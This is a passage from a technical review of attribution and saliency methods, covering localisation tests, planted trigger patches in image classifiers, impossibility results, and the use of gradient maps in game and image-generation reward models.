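Localisation tests compare the map with a mask, which is usually the outline of an object or a box around it. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest pixel in the map lies inside the mask, and reports the share of images with a hit. Overlap first turns the map into a highlighted area H, by keeping only values above a threshold, and divides the area it shares with the mask M by the area they cover together:

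|H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

The third measure is the share of the map's total value, or mass, that lies inside the mask. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, write it as

V = Σᵢ AᵢMᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i and Mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside.

If the mask in the example covers the hand, the pointing game scores map A as a miss, because its highest value is on the face, and map B as a hit. Keeping the two highest regions gives an overlap of 0 for A and 1/2 for B. Map A's share of mass is −0.6, but a share can't be negative. Using absolute values gives 0.27 for A and 0.42 for B. Map B scores higher on every measure, even though map A is exactly right.

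Comparing maps by localisation assumes that the model uses the object and counts it as positive evidence. Nieradzik and colleagues object to using masks to judge accuracy because masks show the regions a network should use, while a map is supposed to show those it actually uses. If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful map has to highlight the background.

Classifiers rely on the background. Adhikari and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and found that when the background came from a neighbouring category, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 82.1% and a vision transformer's fell from 96.5% to 82.5%. A map that put all its attribution on the object would therefore be wrong for many of these predictions. They also found that plain black backgrounds received more attribution than expected, so attribution outside the object doesn't always mean that the pixels there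 gave the model useful evidence.

Reward models are even more likely to use the whole picture, since people judge composition and lighting as well as the main subject. A localisation score can still be informative when the mask marks something the model is known to use.

### Planting the cause

Researchers can train a model to respond to a feature that they add themselves, so that they know both what the model uses and where it is. Engineers call the planted behaviour a trojan, and the feature that sets it off is the trigger.

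Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted triggers in the classifier ResNet-50. For example, a smiley-face emoji made the network label an image "bullfrog", and a clownfish made it label an image "albatross". They pasted a patch 64 pixels wide onto one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels. They also blurred the patch's edges so that the network wouldn't just learn to detect a sharp border. The trained network misclassified at least 85% of the images each patch was meant to affect, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

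They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers, and measured the average distance between each map and a mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods did better than an edge detector, which ignores the model. But most almost always did worse than a blank map with 0 at every pixel. Occlusion was the only method that often did better than the blank map.

The blank map can have a lower average error than a map that makes the trigger obvious to anyone looking at it. The trigger covers 8.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the blank map's average error is 0.082. A map with the correct value of 1 on the whole trigger and 0.1 everywhere else has an average error of 0.092.

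A later version of the paper, retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measures correlation with the mask instead. The faint background then doesn't lower the score, and the map in this example gets a perfect 1. The comparison covered ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Raw gradients, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other perturbation methods modestly beat the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided Grad-CAM did not beat it on average.

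This is the clearest evidence that occlusion can outperform gradient methods, but the test favors occlusion because the trigger is a compact square, the same shape that occlusion hides. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large features and sets of features. They also planted triggers that change the style of the whole image, but left these out of the attribution test. A reward model's preference for photorealism is more like a style trigger than an emoji patch.

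Even here, the mask is an imperfect reference because two of the four patches worked only on one kind of image. A green star, for example, turned "wallet" into "orangutan" but was not meant to affect other objects. The network's prediction therefore depended on both the star and the wallet, but the mask marked only the star. A developer could run the same kind of test on a reward model by adding a small symbol to the winning image in some training comparisons, then checking that the symbol raises the score before comparing maps.

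### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Casper and colleagues gave every method an image that already contained the trigger, but someone who doesn't suspect a fault may never look at such an image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation. They trained classifiers on hand and knee X-rays and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one category. They called a model "spurious" if adding the signal changed its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time.

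The experiment covered raw gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not occlusion. It measured similarity with SSIM, which compares images patch by patch and is also used in weight-randomisation tests. The table shows the similarity between each map and a mask of the tag, for images that contained the tag.

| Model and images | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
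|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, spurious model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, spurious model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the raw gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the spurious one. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the watermark affects the output. The methods also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

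When the images contained no tag, the maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. This is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the two models' maps did differ. But the maps can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and a user with only one model can't make this comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 to 5. For spurious models, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV, a method that tests whether a model responds to a concept chosen by the user, rejected these models.

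*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, but reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some methods. This comparison is more useful to a laboratory ranking methods than to a developer who has one reward model and no non-spurious version of it.

Attribution has also helped to detect planted faults automatically. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors that use patterns in attribution values to separate altered networks from clean ones. For networks that identify malicious PDF files, the best detector had an ROC-AUC of 0.99, meaning it would rank a random altered network above a random clean one 99% of the time. According to the report, the choice of reference input strongly affects integrated gradients, and the approach may not work for networks that find or outline objects in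 images, because triggers there often leave no clear trace in the attributions.

### Methods as local approximations

Disagreement between methods is easier to understand if each one answers a different question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model to the real one. The methods differ in the altered copies of the input that the linear model has to describe, and in whether it has to match the real model's outputs or its gradients. In general form, each method chooses

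g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here f is the real model, g is a linear one, x₀ is the input, ξ is a random alteration of it, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g.

| Method | Altered copies | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Output |
| Gradient times input | Slight dimming | Gradient |
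| Integrated gradients | Dimming by any factor down to black | Gradient |
| Occlusion | One region altered at a time | Output |
| LIME | Random regions hidden, with most weight on copies near the original | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Random regions hidden, with Shapley weights | Output |

SmoothGrad can be described as fitting a linear model to the reward model near an input x₀. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so the best fit is the w with the smallest average squared distance to the reward model's gradients around x₀. That w is the mean of those gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. This approach doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT.

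The table also explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in models trained on criminal records. Raw gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The methods in the first pair add noise to the input, while those in the second scale it.

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate for every kind of alteration unless the model is simple. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. For any explanation that is accurate on one set of altered copies, there is another set on which its worst error is at least d. In the earlier toy reward, occlusion gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and correctly predicts the score when exactly one region is black. If both duplicate regions are black, it predicts a score of 2, but the true score is 1.

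For a reward model, this means choosing the alteration before the method. A developer who plans to nudge pixels along the reward's gradient needs a method that describes small changes, while one who wants to know whether a watermark raises the score needs to remove the watermark. Han and colleagues' proof covers any function, including a reward, but they don't test reward models.

### An impossibility theorem

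Integrated gradients and Shapley values are popular partly because they satisfy completeness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property can make a map useless for predicting what happens when a region changes.

Three rewards for a single region with brightness a show the problem:

- R₁ = min(0.8, 2a)
- R₂ = a
- R₃ = 5a/3 up to a = 0.6, and 1.6 − a above it

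At a = 0.8 all three rewards equal 0.8, and at black they all equal 0, so every complete method must give the region an attribution of 0.8 in each case. But brightening the region slightly leaves R₁ unchanged, raises R₂ and lowers R₃, and the attribution can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the image, such as "brightening this region raises the score" and "brightening it lowers the score". Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models that fit the second. Then

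specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing. The result has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The reference input includes values outside the range of changes that the user asks about. A black reference usually meets this condition when the question is about a small change to a bright region.
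- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple bends elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough.

These premises don't involve categories or probabilities, so the theorem applies to reward models too. It is a worst-case result, and a trained model may be more regular than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and suitable reference inputs, any complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

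They also tested classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. The task was to predict from the map how the output would respond when one pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. On tabular data, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. Testing single pixels is severe because people usually read these maps by region, so the experiments are weaker evidence about whether the total attribution for a face or a hand is informative.

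The theorem doesn't cover every method, model or question. The raw gradient is not complete, and it correctly shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. Linear models are too simple to meet the third premise, and most methods describe them correctly. Complete methods can also still show how the score differs from that of the reference input.

The most general way out is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of change, and we want to know whether changes of up to δ can move it by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues try n random changes and report an effect only if one of them exceeds the threshold. This test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

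1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The number of runs rises steeply when several features change together, reaching about 20,000 in the paper's ten-pixel example. Occlusion uses the same idea but takes less computation, because it makes one specific change to a region and records the result. This helps explain why it did well on planted patches, where removing the patch was the right change to try.

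### Later limits and assumptions

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how informative an explanation is by how many possible models it rules out beyond those that the prediction already excludes. Under weak or no assumptions about the model, common explanations are not informative in this sense. They become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust, where robust means that small changes to the input can't change the output much. A developer who trained a reward model with a penalty on large gradients would have some basis for assuming robustness.

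*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The program Lean has checked the proof. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions add up. Suppose warm light and sharp focus nearly always occur together in the winning images. One training run may produce a reward model that relies mainly on the light, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the focus. A faithful ranking must differ between the two models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for one of them or leave the two features tied, and so be incomplete.

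When comparing methods, a developer may see the map change after retraining and attribute the change to the method. Computing maps for several training runs would show whether the models themselves differ.

### Tests on larger classifiers

Better classifiers don't necessarily produce better-localised maps. In 2026, Cedro and Chlebus tested networks with 6.9 million to 303 million parameters, the largest being the vision transformer ViT-L/16. They produced maps with five methods, including raw gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and compared them with outlines of pets and of diseased areas in chest X-rays. In most comparisons, larger models scored no higher than smaller ones, and sometimes lower. Some models predicted accurately but had localisation scores close to zero.

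A score near zero may mean that the model relies on something outside the outline or that the attribution method failed. The outlines also range in average size from 29.7% of the image for pets to 1.4% for collapsed lungs. A map with the same value everywhere would put those same percentages of its mass inside the outlines, so raw scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

The Grad-CAM results for the transformers need particular caution. Cedro and Chlebus took the features from a point after the last attention step. If the classifier uses only the summary token, the patch tokens no longer affect its answer at that point, so a poor map could come from the choice of layer rather than the size of the model.

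One of their measures, Dual-Polarity Precision, would also need changing for reward models because it gives credit for positive values inside the outline and negative values outside it. This suits a pet classifier, but a reward model that penalises a deformed hand should produce negative values on the hand itself. ViT-L/16 is also small by current standards. The reward model that Ban and colleagues built on Qwen3.6-27B has about 90 times as many parameters, and these tests don't show how maps behave at that size.

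Some recent work uses attribution maps only to choose regions to test. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers including ViT-B/16, Swin and ConvNeXt by finding a few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. For each feature, the program uses a Grad-CAM map to choose a region, blurs it, and checks whether the feature switches off. If the feature stays on, the program adds weaker parts of the map and then tries another attribution method. If none of these attempts works, it leaves the feature without a location.

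In a study with 465 participants, those who saw these explanations predicted the classifier's answers on new images better than those who saw explanations from two rival methods. The difference was significant in two of three tasks. The rivals were not ordinary attribution maps, so the study doesn't show how much the blurring check contributed. The check does guard against one error that Adebayo and colleagues found, because a highlighted tag that has no effect on the feature would fail the check.

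## What have these methods found in visual reward models?

Michaud and colleagues applied attribution methods to reward models for simple games. The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch the agent play. If the agent plays badly, either the reward or the agent's training may be at fault, so the researchers examined the reward directly. They also expected rewards to be easier to understand than agents, because a goal is often simpler than the behavior needed to reach it.

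Each model was trained to predict the game's true reward on frames from an expert agent's play. Such data are cleaner than human choices between clips, so these models had a better chance than most of learning the intended rule, but some still learned a different one.

### A gridworld reward that used one frame out of two

The gridworlds are greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels in which an agent has to reach a goal. In the first environment, the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes the frames before and after a move, s and s′, and returns R(s, s′).

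The game's reward rule needs both frames. The agent hides the goal in s′ when it stands on it, so the rule compares the goal's position in s with the agent's position in s′. Michaud and colleagues plotted the size of the raw gradient and found it far larger in s′ than in s. The model therefore seemed to ignore s, the frame that shows where the goal was. They guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. This shortcut gives the right answer throughout this environment because the goal disappears only when the agent reaches it.

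The map alone couldn't establish this rule because it showed the size of the gradient but not whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward. A gradient near zero in s could also have come from saturation. Hand-made frames later confirmed the rule.

The second environment has a goal in both places, and the true reward is 1 for reaching either. When the agent reaches one goal, the other stays visible, so the model returned about 0 instead of 1. Everywhere else it returned slightly negative values. Agents trained on these values still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal gave a higher reward than anything else. The shortcut would fail badly in a world containing an object that removes all the goals, because the model would reward the agent for going to that object while the true reward would be zero.

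### The ball in Breakout and the score in Seaquest

The Atari reward models take four consecutive frames and predict whether the player has just scored. Objects in these games cover blocks of neighbouring pixels, so Michaud and colleagues used occlusion with soft blurred spots instead of raw gradients. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, blurring the ball tended to change the predicted reward most, as one would hope, since the player scores when the ball hits a brick. In Seaquest, a submarine game, occlusion highlighted the score display most consistently.

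The difference comes from timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame in which the player earns the reward, so the model only has to detect that some pixels in the display have changed, without identifying the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, which is too late to help predict the reward.

With the display removed from the frames, the Breakout model still returned 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. Occlusion had therefore correctly identified which model depended on the display. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score whenever Atari games are used to test reward learning, since a model can otherwise predict the reward without learning much about the game.

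### A change in the reward may not change the agent

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a noisier reward trains a worse agent. They trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score on screen. Some agents learned from the true reward and others from the learned reward, which had been fitted to frames that included the score. The table shows how many points the agents earned in the game itself.

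| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the display lowered the scores of agents with the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. The occlusion maps would have led one to expect a larger drop in Seaquest, where the reward model lost its main source of information, than in Breakout, where the model's output hardly changed.

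The agents trained on the true reward also lost points, 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout. The true reward doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so these losses must come either from the agents, which may use the display themselves, or from chance differences between training runs. We can't separate these causes because the table gives one figure per condition and no measure of spread. It does show that a large change in a reward model's output doesn't necessarily ruin the agent's performance.

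Theory gives a reason for this. An agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, and some changes to the reward leave the best behaviour the same. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is one example. Another is potential shaping, which Michaud and colleagues mention as a well-known case:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of a single frame, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. The best policy is the same under R and R′. But the gradient with respect to the later frame becomes

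∂R′/∂s′ = ∂R/∂s′ + γ ∂Φ/∂s′

Since Φ can be any function, it can add almost any pattern to the map without changing what the agent should do. This problem doesn't arise for reward models that rank images under the Bradley–Terry rule, because two such models that agree on every preference probability have the same image gradients. A map of a game reward therefore reveals less about behaviour than a map of an image score reveals about preferences.

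A small change in reward can also matter a great deal if it swaps the best and second-best outcomes, because the agent will then pursue the wrong one. Gradient and occlusion maps measure only the size of a change in the reward, not whether it alters this ranking. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the maps are conservative, in that they highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They suggest EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, as a starting point for methods that would ignore changes with no effect on behaviour. They also warn that a map showing no obvious faults could create a false sense of security, because the methods aren't guaranteed to reveal a fault.

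### Reward maps and value maps in Gopher

An attribution map of an agent's Q-value, its estimate of future reward, can differ from a map of the reward for the same frame. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots from a gopher. The agent earned 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, and it kept a separate Q-value for each source of reward. One version also learned to predict the immediate rewards.

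Lu and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a moment just after the farmer had filled a hole. The map of the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. The map of the predicted reward highlighted the farmer's body and the ground at the far left, which they describe as relevant but imprecise. They suggest that a reward concerns only the next step, whereas a Q-value compresses many future steps into one number and can distort the link between cause and effect.

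The comparison shows only one moment of play, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. It also doesn't show that the map of the Q-value is wrong. The network may use the displayed score to estimate how far the game has progressed, in which case an accurate map should mark it. Testing this would require changing the scoreboard and recording the Q-value again.

Training a model to predict reward doesn't reliably stop it from relying on the scoreboard either, as the Seaquest result shows. Lu and colleagues gave that model the true value of each separate reward during training. Another version received only the total and had to work out how to split it. Its maps marked irrelevant things, such as a flying bird, or had no clear focus.

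### From game rewards to image-generation rewards

Besides the two methods they report in detail, Michaud and colleagues tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Shapley values, and found that these performed poorly on their reward models. They give no figures and don't say what counted as poor. The cause could be the methods themselves, the choice of reference input or, for Shapley values, too few samples. Michaud and colleagues recommend matching the method to the scale of the features, with raw gradients for inputs where single pixels matter and blurring for images where features cover larger blocks.

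The evidence cited here on image-generation reward models comes only from gradients, with none from occlusion or Shapley methods. Most of it is from studies that used the gradients to train a generator rather than to explain a score.

### Gradient maps and human fault maps

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a gradient map with human judgement. It introduces RichHF-18K, a collection of about 18,000 generated images with human fault maps. Three annotators marked points on each image where something was implausible, such as a hand with too many fingers, and points where the image didn't match its prompt. Each point stands for a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. Averaging the three annotators' discs gives one map for implausible content and another for misalignment with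 the prompt.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict both maps from the image and the prompt, using 16,000 of the annotated images. Their baseline for misalignment was the raw gradient of an ordinary CLIP model's similarity score. In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) later trained a larger predictor on the same data and repeated the baseline's figures. The table shows how well each map matched the human misalignment maps on test images that had at least one marked point. The AUC is roughly the chance that a marked pixel ranks above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

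| Source of the map | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP gradient | 0.015 | 0.643 |
| Predictor of Liang and colleagues | 0.212 | 0.841 |
| Predictor of Guo and colleagues | 0.225 | Not given |

The CLIP gradient had almost no linear relationship with the human maps, but it ranked marked pixels above unmarked ones somewhat more often than chance (AUC 0.643). The two results can differ because a few pixels with extreme gradients can dominate a correlation, while the AUC uses only the order of the pixels. Part of the AUC may reflect where things are in a picture. People often mark the main subject, so a map that always favoured the centre might also score above 0.5, but the comparison doesn't include one.

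The CLIP gradient also did badly on the 144 of 995 test images in which no annotator had marked any misalignment. The correct fault map for these images was blank, and the mean squared error was 0.00551 for the CLIP gradient and 0.00006 for the better version of the predictor. A trained predictor can learn to return a blank map, but a gradient map marks the pixels to which the score is most sensitive, and even an image without faults has such pixels.

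### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

These figures measure agreement with people, not whether the gradient correctly describes CLIP. An accurate map of CLIP's similarity should also include the parts of the picture that match the prompt, which people leave unmarked. The comparison doesn't test faithfulness, which would require changing the highlighted pixels and measuring the similarity again.

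CLIP is also not a preference model, since it was trained to match images with captions rather than to predict which images people like. On the same test set, its similarity score had a correlation of only 0.185 with the annotators' ratings of how well each image matched its prompt. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on preferences, reached 0.346, but Liang and colleagues made no gradient maps for it. Because CLIP's score correlates so weakly with human ratings, there is little reason to expect even a perfect map of that score to match human marks.

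PickScore's correlation with the ratings for implausible content was 0.010. Taken at face value, this means a faithful map of PickScore would seldom highlight the deformed hands that people mark. However, the test set mixes many prompts, and the arbitrary constant in PickScore's scores can differ between prompts. This can lower the correlation even if PickScore ranks the images for each prompt well.

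The trained predictors' correlations are also low, which suggests that the human maps are hard to match. Liang and colleagues point out that it is unclear where to mark an object that the prompt asks for but the picture lacks. Correlations were much higher for implausible content, where there is usually something visible to mark: 0.556 for their predictor and 0.571 for Guo and colleagues' predictor. Neither study tested an attribution method on that task.

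Guo and colleagues built their predictor on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The predictor first draws boxes around possible flaws, then writes an assessment, and finally gives scores and fault maps. Its alignment scores had a correlation of 0.808 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the earlier predictor, but the correlation of its misalignment maps rose only from 0.212 to 0.225. Drawing the boxes improved the misalignment maps, whose correlation at an earlier stage of training was 0.224 with that step and 0.160 without it.

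A predicted fault map is not an attribution map, even when the same model produces both the map and the score. In this model, a separate decoder produces the map and is trained to agree with the annotators, so the score does not necessarily depend on the regions that the decoder marks.

### Gradient masks for safer images

Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, used gradient maps to decide which parts of an image a generator should learn to change. Their main target was Stable Diffusion v1.4, which sometimes makes sexualised images from neutral prompts. An existing method, DRaFT, fine-tunes the generator by passing the reward's gradient back through its last steps. This can raise the reward but also change the whole picture. Xing and colleagues added a penalty for changes outside the problem area, so that training maximises

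R(I_new, p) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I_old − I_new)‖

I_old and I_new are the images that the original and fine-tuned generators, respectively, produce from the same starting noise. The mask M is 1 in the area that needs correcting and 0 elsewhere, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

For sexual and violent content, Xing and colleagues took the reward from convolutional classifiers, reversing the sign so that less explicit images scored higher. To make the mask, they took the classifier's raw gradient map, smoothed it, removed values below a threshold, kept the main connected areas and enlarged them slightly. For deformed content, they used the predictor from RichHF-18K, which outputs fault maps directly and so needs no attribution.

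Eleven annotators per prompt compared images from 100 prompts with the originals. For the safety reward, plain DRaFT made 59% of the images less sexualised and 11% more so, while 52% matched their prompts less well or had more artefacts. With the mask, 69% were less sexualised and 1% more so, and 26% got worse in the other respects. The mask also helped a method that steers the generator with the reward's gradient without retraining it. The share of images that got worse in other respects fell from 42% to 27%, while the share that became less sexualised hardly changed, from 48% to 51%.

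These results show that a gradient map can be accurate enough to choose a rough area, but not that it was accurate in detail, because smoothing, thresholding and enlarging remove most of the detail. Choosing a rough area suits gradient maps, whose totals over a region tend to be more stable than their values for single pixels. The main evaluation had no condition with a random or central mask, so some of the benefit may come from keeping most of the picture unchanged, which nearly any mask would do. The models behind these maps are content classifiers used as rewards, so the result may not carry over to a preference model, whose score can depend on the whole picture.

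### Turning the reward gradient upside down

A second group used gradients of actual preference models and found that the resulting maps looked wrong. In *SGA-Flow-GRPO*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image generators. Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt, scores them, and makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely. It gives every part of an image the same credit, including background that had little to do with the score. Yang and colleagues planned to use the gradients of PickScore and ImageReward to find the regions that mattered and give them more credit.

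For each pixel u, they computed the length Gᵤ of the gradient over the three colour values. In their example images, the large values often fell outside what the prompt described. They reasoned that the gradient shows where the image would have to change to raise the reward, so background regions and regions that don't fit the prompt can have large gradients. They therefore inverted the map to give more credit to pixels with small gradients.

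This observation comes from a few pictures, and no one counted how often it happens. But it fits the toy reward, whose raw gradient marked only region d, which added nothing. If a preference model's score has levelled off because the requested object is already clearly visible, the gradient on that object will be small.

Inverting the map doesn't solve the problem in general, because a small gradient can mean either that the score has levelled off or that the region never mattered. For the toy reward, the inverted map would correctly favour regions a, b and c over d. But if the picture had a fifth region that the formula didn't use, that region would also have a gradient of zero, and the inverted map would give it as much credit as region a.

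### How the inverted map is scaled

Some pixels have extreme gradients, and simple rescaling lets them dominate. Take five pixels with gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Inverting them and stretching the result to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, so the first four look almost the same. Yang and colleagues avoid this with the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. The credit for pixel u is

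Sᵤ = σ(−(Gᵤ − median(G)) / (τ · MAD(G)))

where τ controls how sharply the credit changes. In the example, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1. With τ = 0.1, the credits are very nearly 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and they would stay the same if the largest gradient were 1,000.

The example also shows that the formula works almost like an on-off switch. A pixel one MAD above the median gets a credit of σ(−10), or about 0.00005, and a pixel one MAD below gets about 0.99995. By the definition of the MAD, at least half of all pixels are at least one MAD from the median. The map therefore gives roughly half the image full credit and the other half none, whether the requested object fills the frame or occupies one corner. Yang and colleagues reject on-off masks from segmentation software because of their abrupt edges, but their own map becomes smoother only when pixels are combined into the larger patches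 the generator uses. The largest of the four τ values they tried, 0.1, worked best, so an even smoother map might do better.

### Results in training

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and tested it on GenEval, which uses automatic rules to check whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions in its prompt. The table compares the method's overall score with those of other methods.

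| Training method | Steps | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,000 | 0.94 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,800 | 0.95 |

The position score rose from 0.85 with Flow-GRPO to 0.91, and the score for matching attributes to the right objects rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Without classifier-free guidance, which normally makes the generator follow its prompt more closely, training raised the overall score from 0.27 to 0.94.

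The method has two parts. The first splits the generator's likelihood into one value per patch, so that training can treat patches differently. In an ablation, this part accounted for most of the large reduction in training time shown in the table. Adding the second part, the gradient map, didn't markedly change the training speed but raised the final score further.

Computing the gradient made scoring images take about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long. Scoring a batch of 16 images with PickScore took 0.343 seconds instead of 0.162. These figures cover only the scoring, so training as a whole slows down by a smaller factor.

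### Why better training does not validate the map

In the main experiment, GenEval alone decided which images counted as good, but its rules have no usable derivative, so Yang and colleagues took the gradients for the map from PickScore and ImageReward. The map therefore could not have explained the score that the generator learned to maximise. It may have worked because it tended to pick out the main subject, or because it restricted each update to part of the image. Yang and colleagues report no training run with a random map or with the original, uninverted one, which could have distinguished these possibilities.

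*STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) got similar benefits without a reward gradient. It also gave different parts of the image different amounts of credit under Flow-GRPO, but it took the weights from a map of the generator's own attention, which measures how strongly each part of the image draws on the words of the prompt. This map contains no information about the reward model, yet GenEval rose from 0.95 with the study's version of Flow-GRPO to 0.976, and training took less than 2% longer. The two studies have different baselines, so their final scores don't show which map is better.

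Guo and colleagues also improved a generator with fault maps from their trained predictor. When they added these maps to the overall score as a reward for each pixel, the generator's average ImageReward score rose from 1.029 to 1.100. Gradients of a preference model, a generator's attention and predictions of human marks all helped in training even though they describe different things, so an improvement in training can't show that a map explains a reward.

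### Do reward gradients predict measured changes?

Gradient maps are based on the assumption that a larger derivative means a larger effect. *RiDEx* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures relevant to this assumption for two preference models, PickScore and HPSv2.1. The researchers wanted to train generators faster, and they took derivatives with respect to the generator's output at one step rather than the pixels of a finished image.

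At each step, the generator predicts a direction in which to move the unfinished image. Yan and colleagues shifted this prediction slightly along the reward's gradient, once forwards and once backwards, and let the generator finish both images. The measured slope is

d = (R₊ − R₋) / 2r

where R₊ and R₋ are the two final scores and r is the size of the shift relative to the prediction. They compared d with the slope that backpropagation gives at the starting point. In a perfectly linear model the two would be equal.

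With r = 0.005, a shift of half a percent, the measured and calculated slopes had the same sign in all 32 cases for both reward models. However, the measured slope was typically only about a fifth of the calculated one, with a median ratio of 0.202 for HPSv2.1 and 0.213 for PickScore. The ratio also varied widely between cases. For HPSv2.1, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.068 to 0.381, so multiplying every gradient by the same factor would not correct the error. Reducing r from 0.01 to 0.001 lowered the average relative error for HPSv2.1 only from 0.784 to 0.665.

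They then tested whether the size of the gradient could at least predict which of two cases would show the larger change in score at r = 0.0025. The 32 cases form 496 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each predictor ordered correctly.

| Predictor | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
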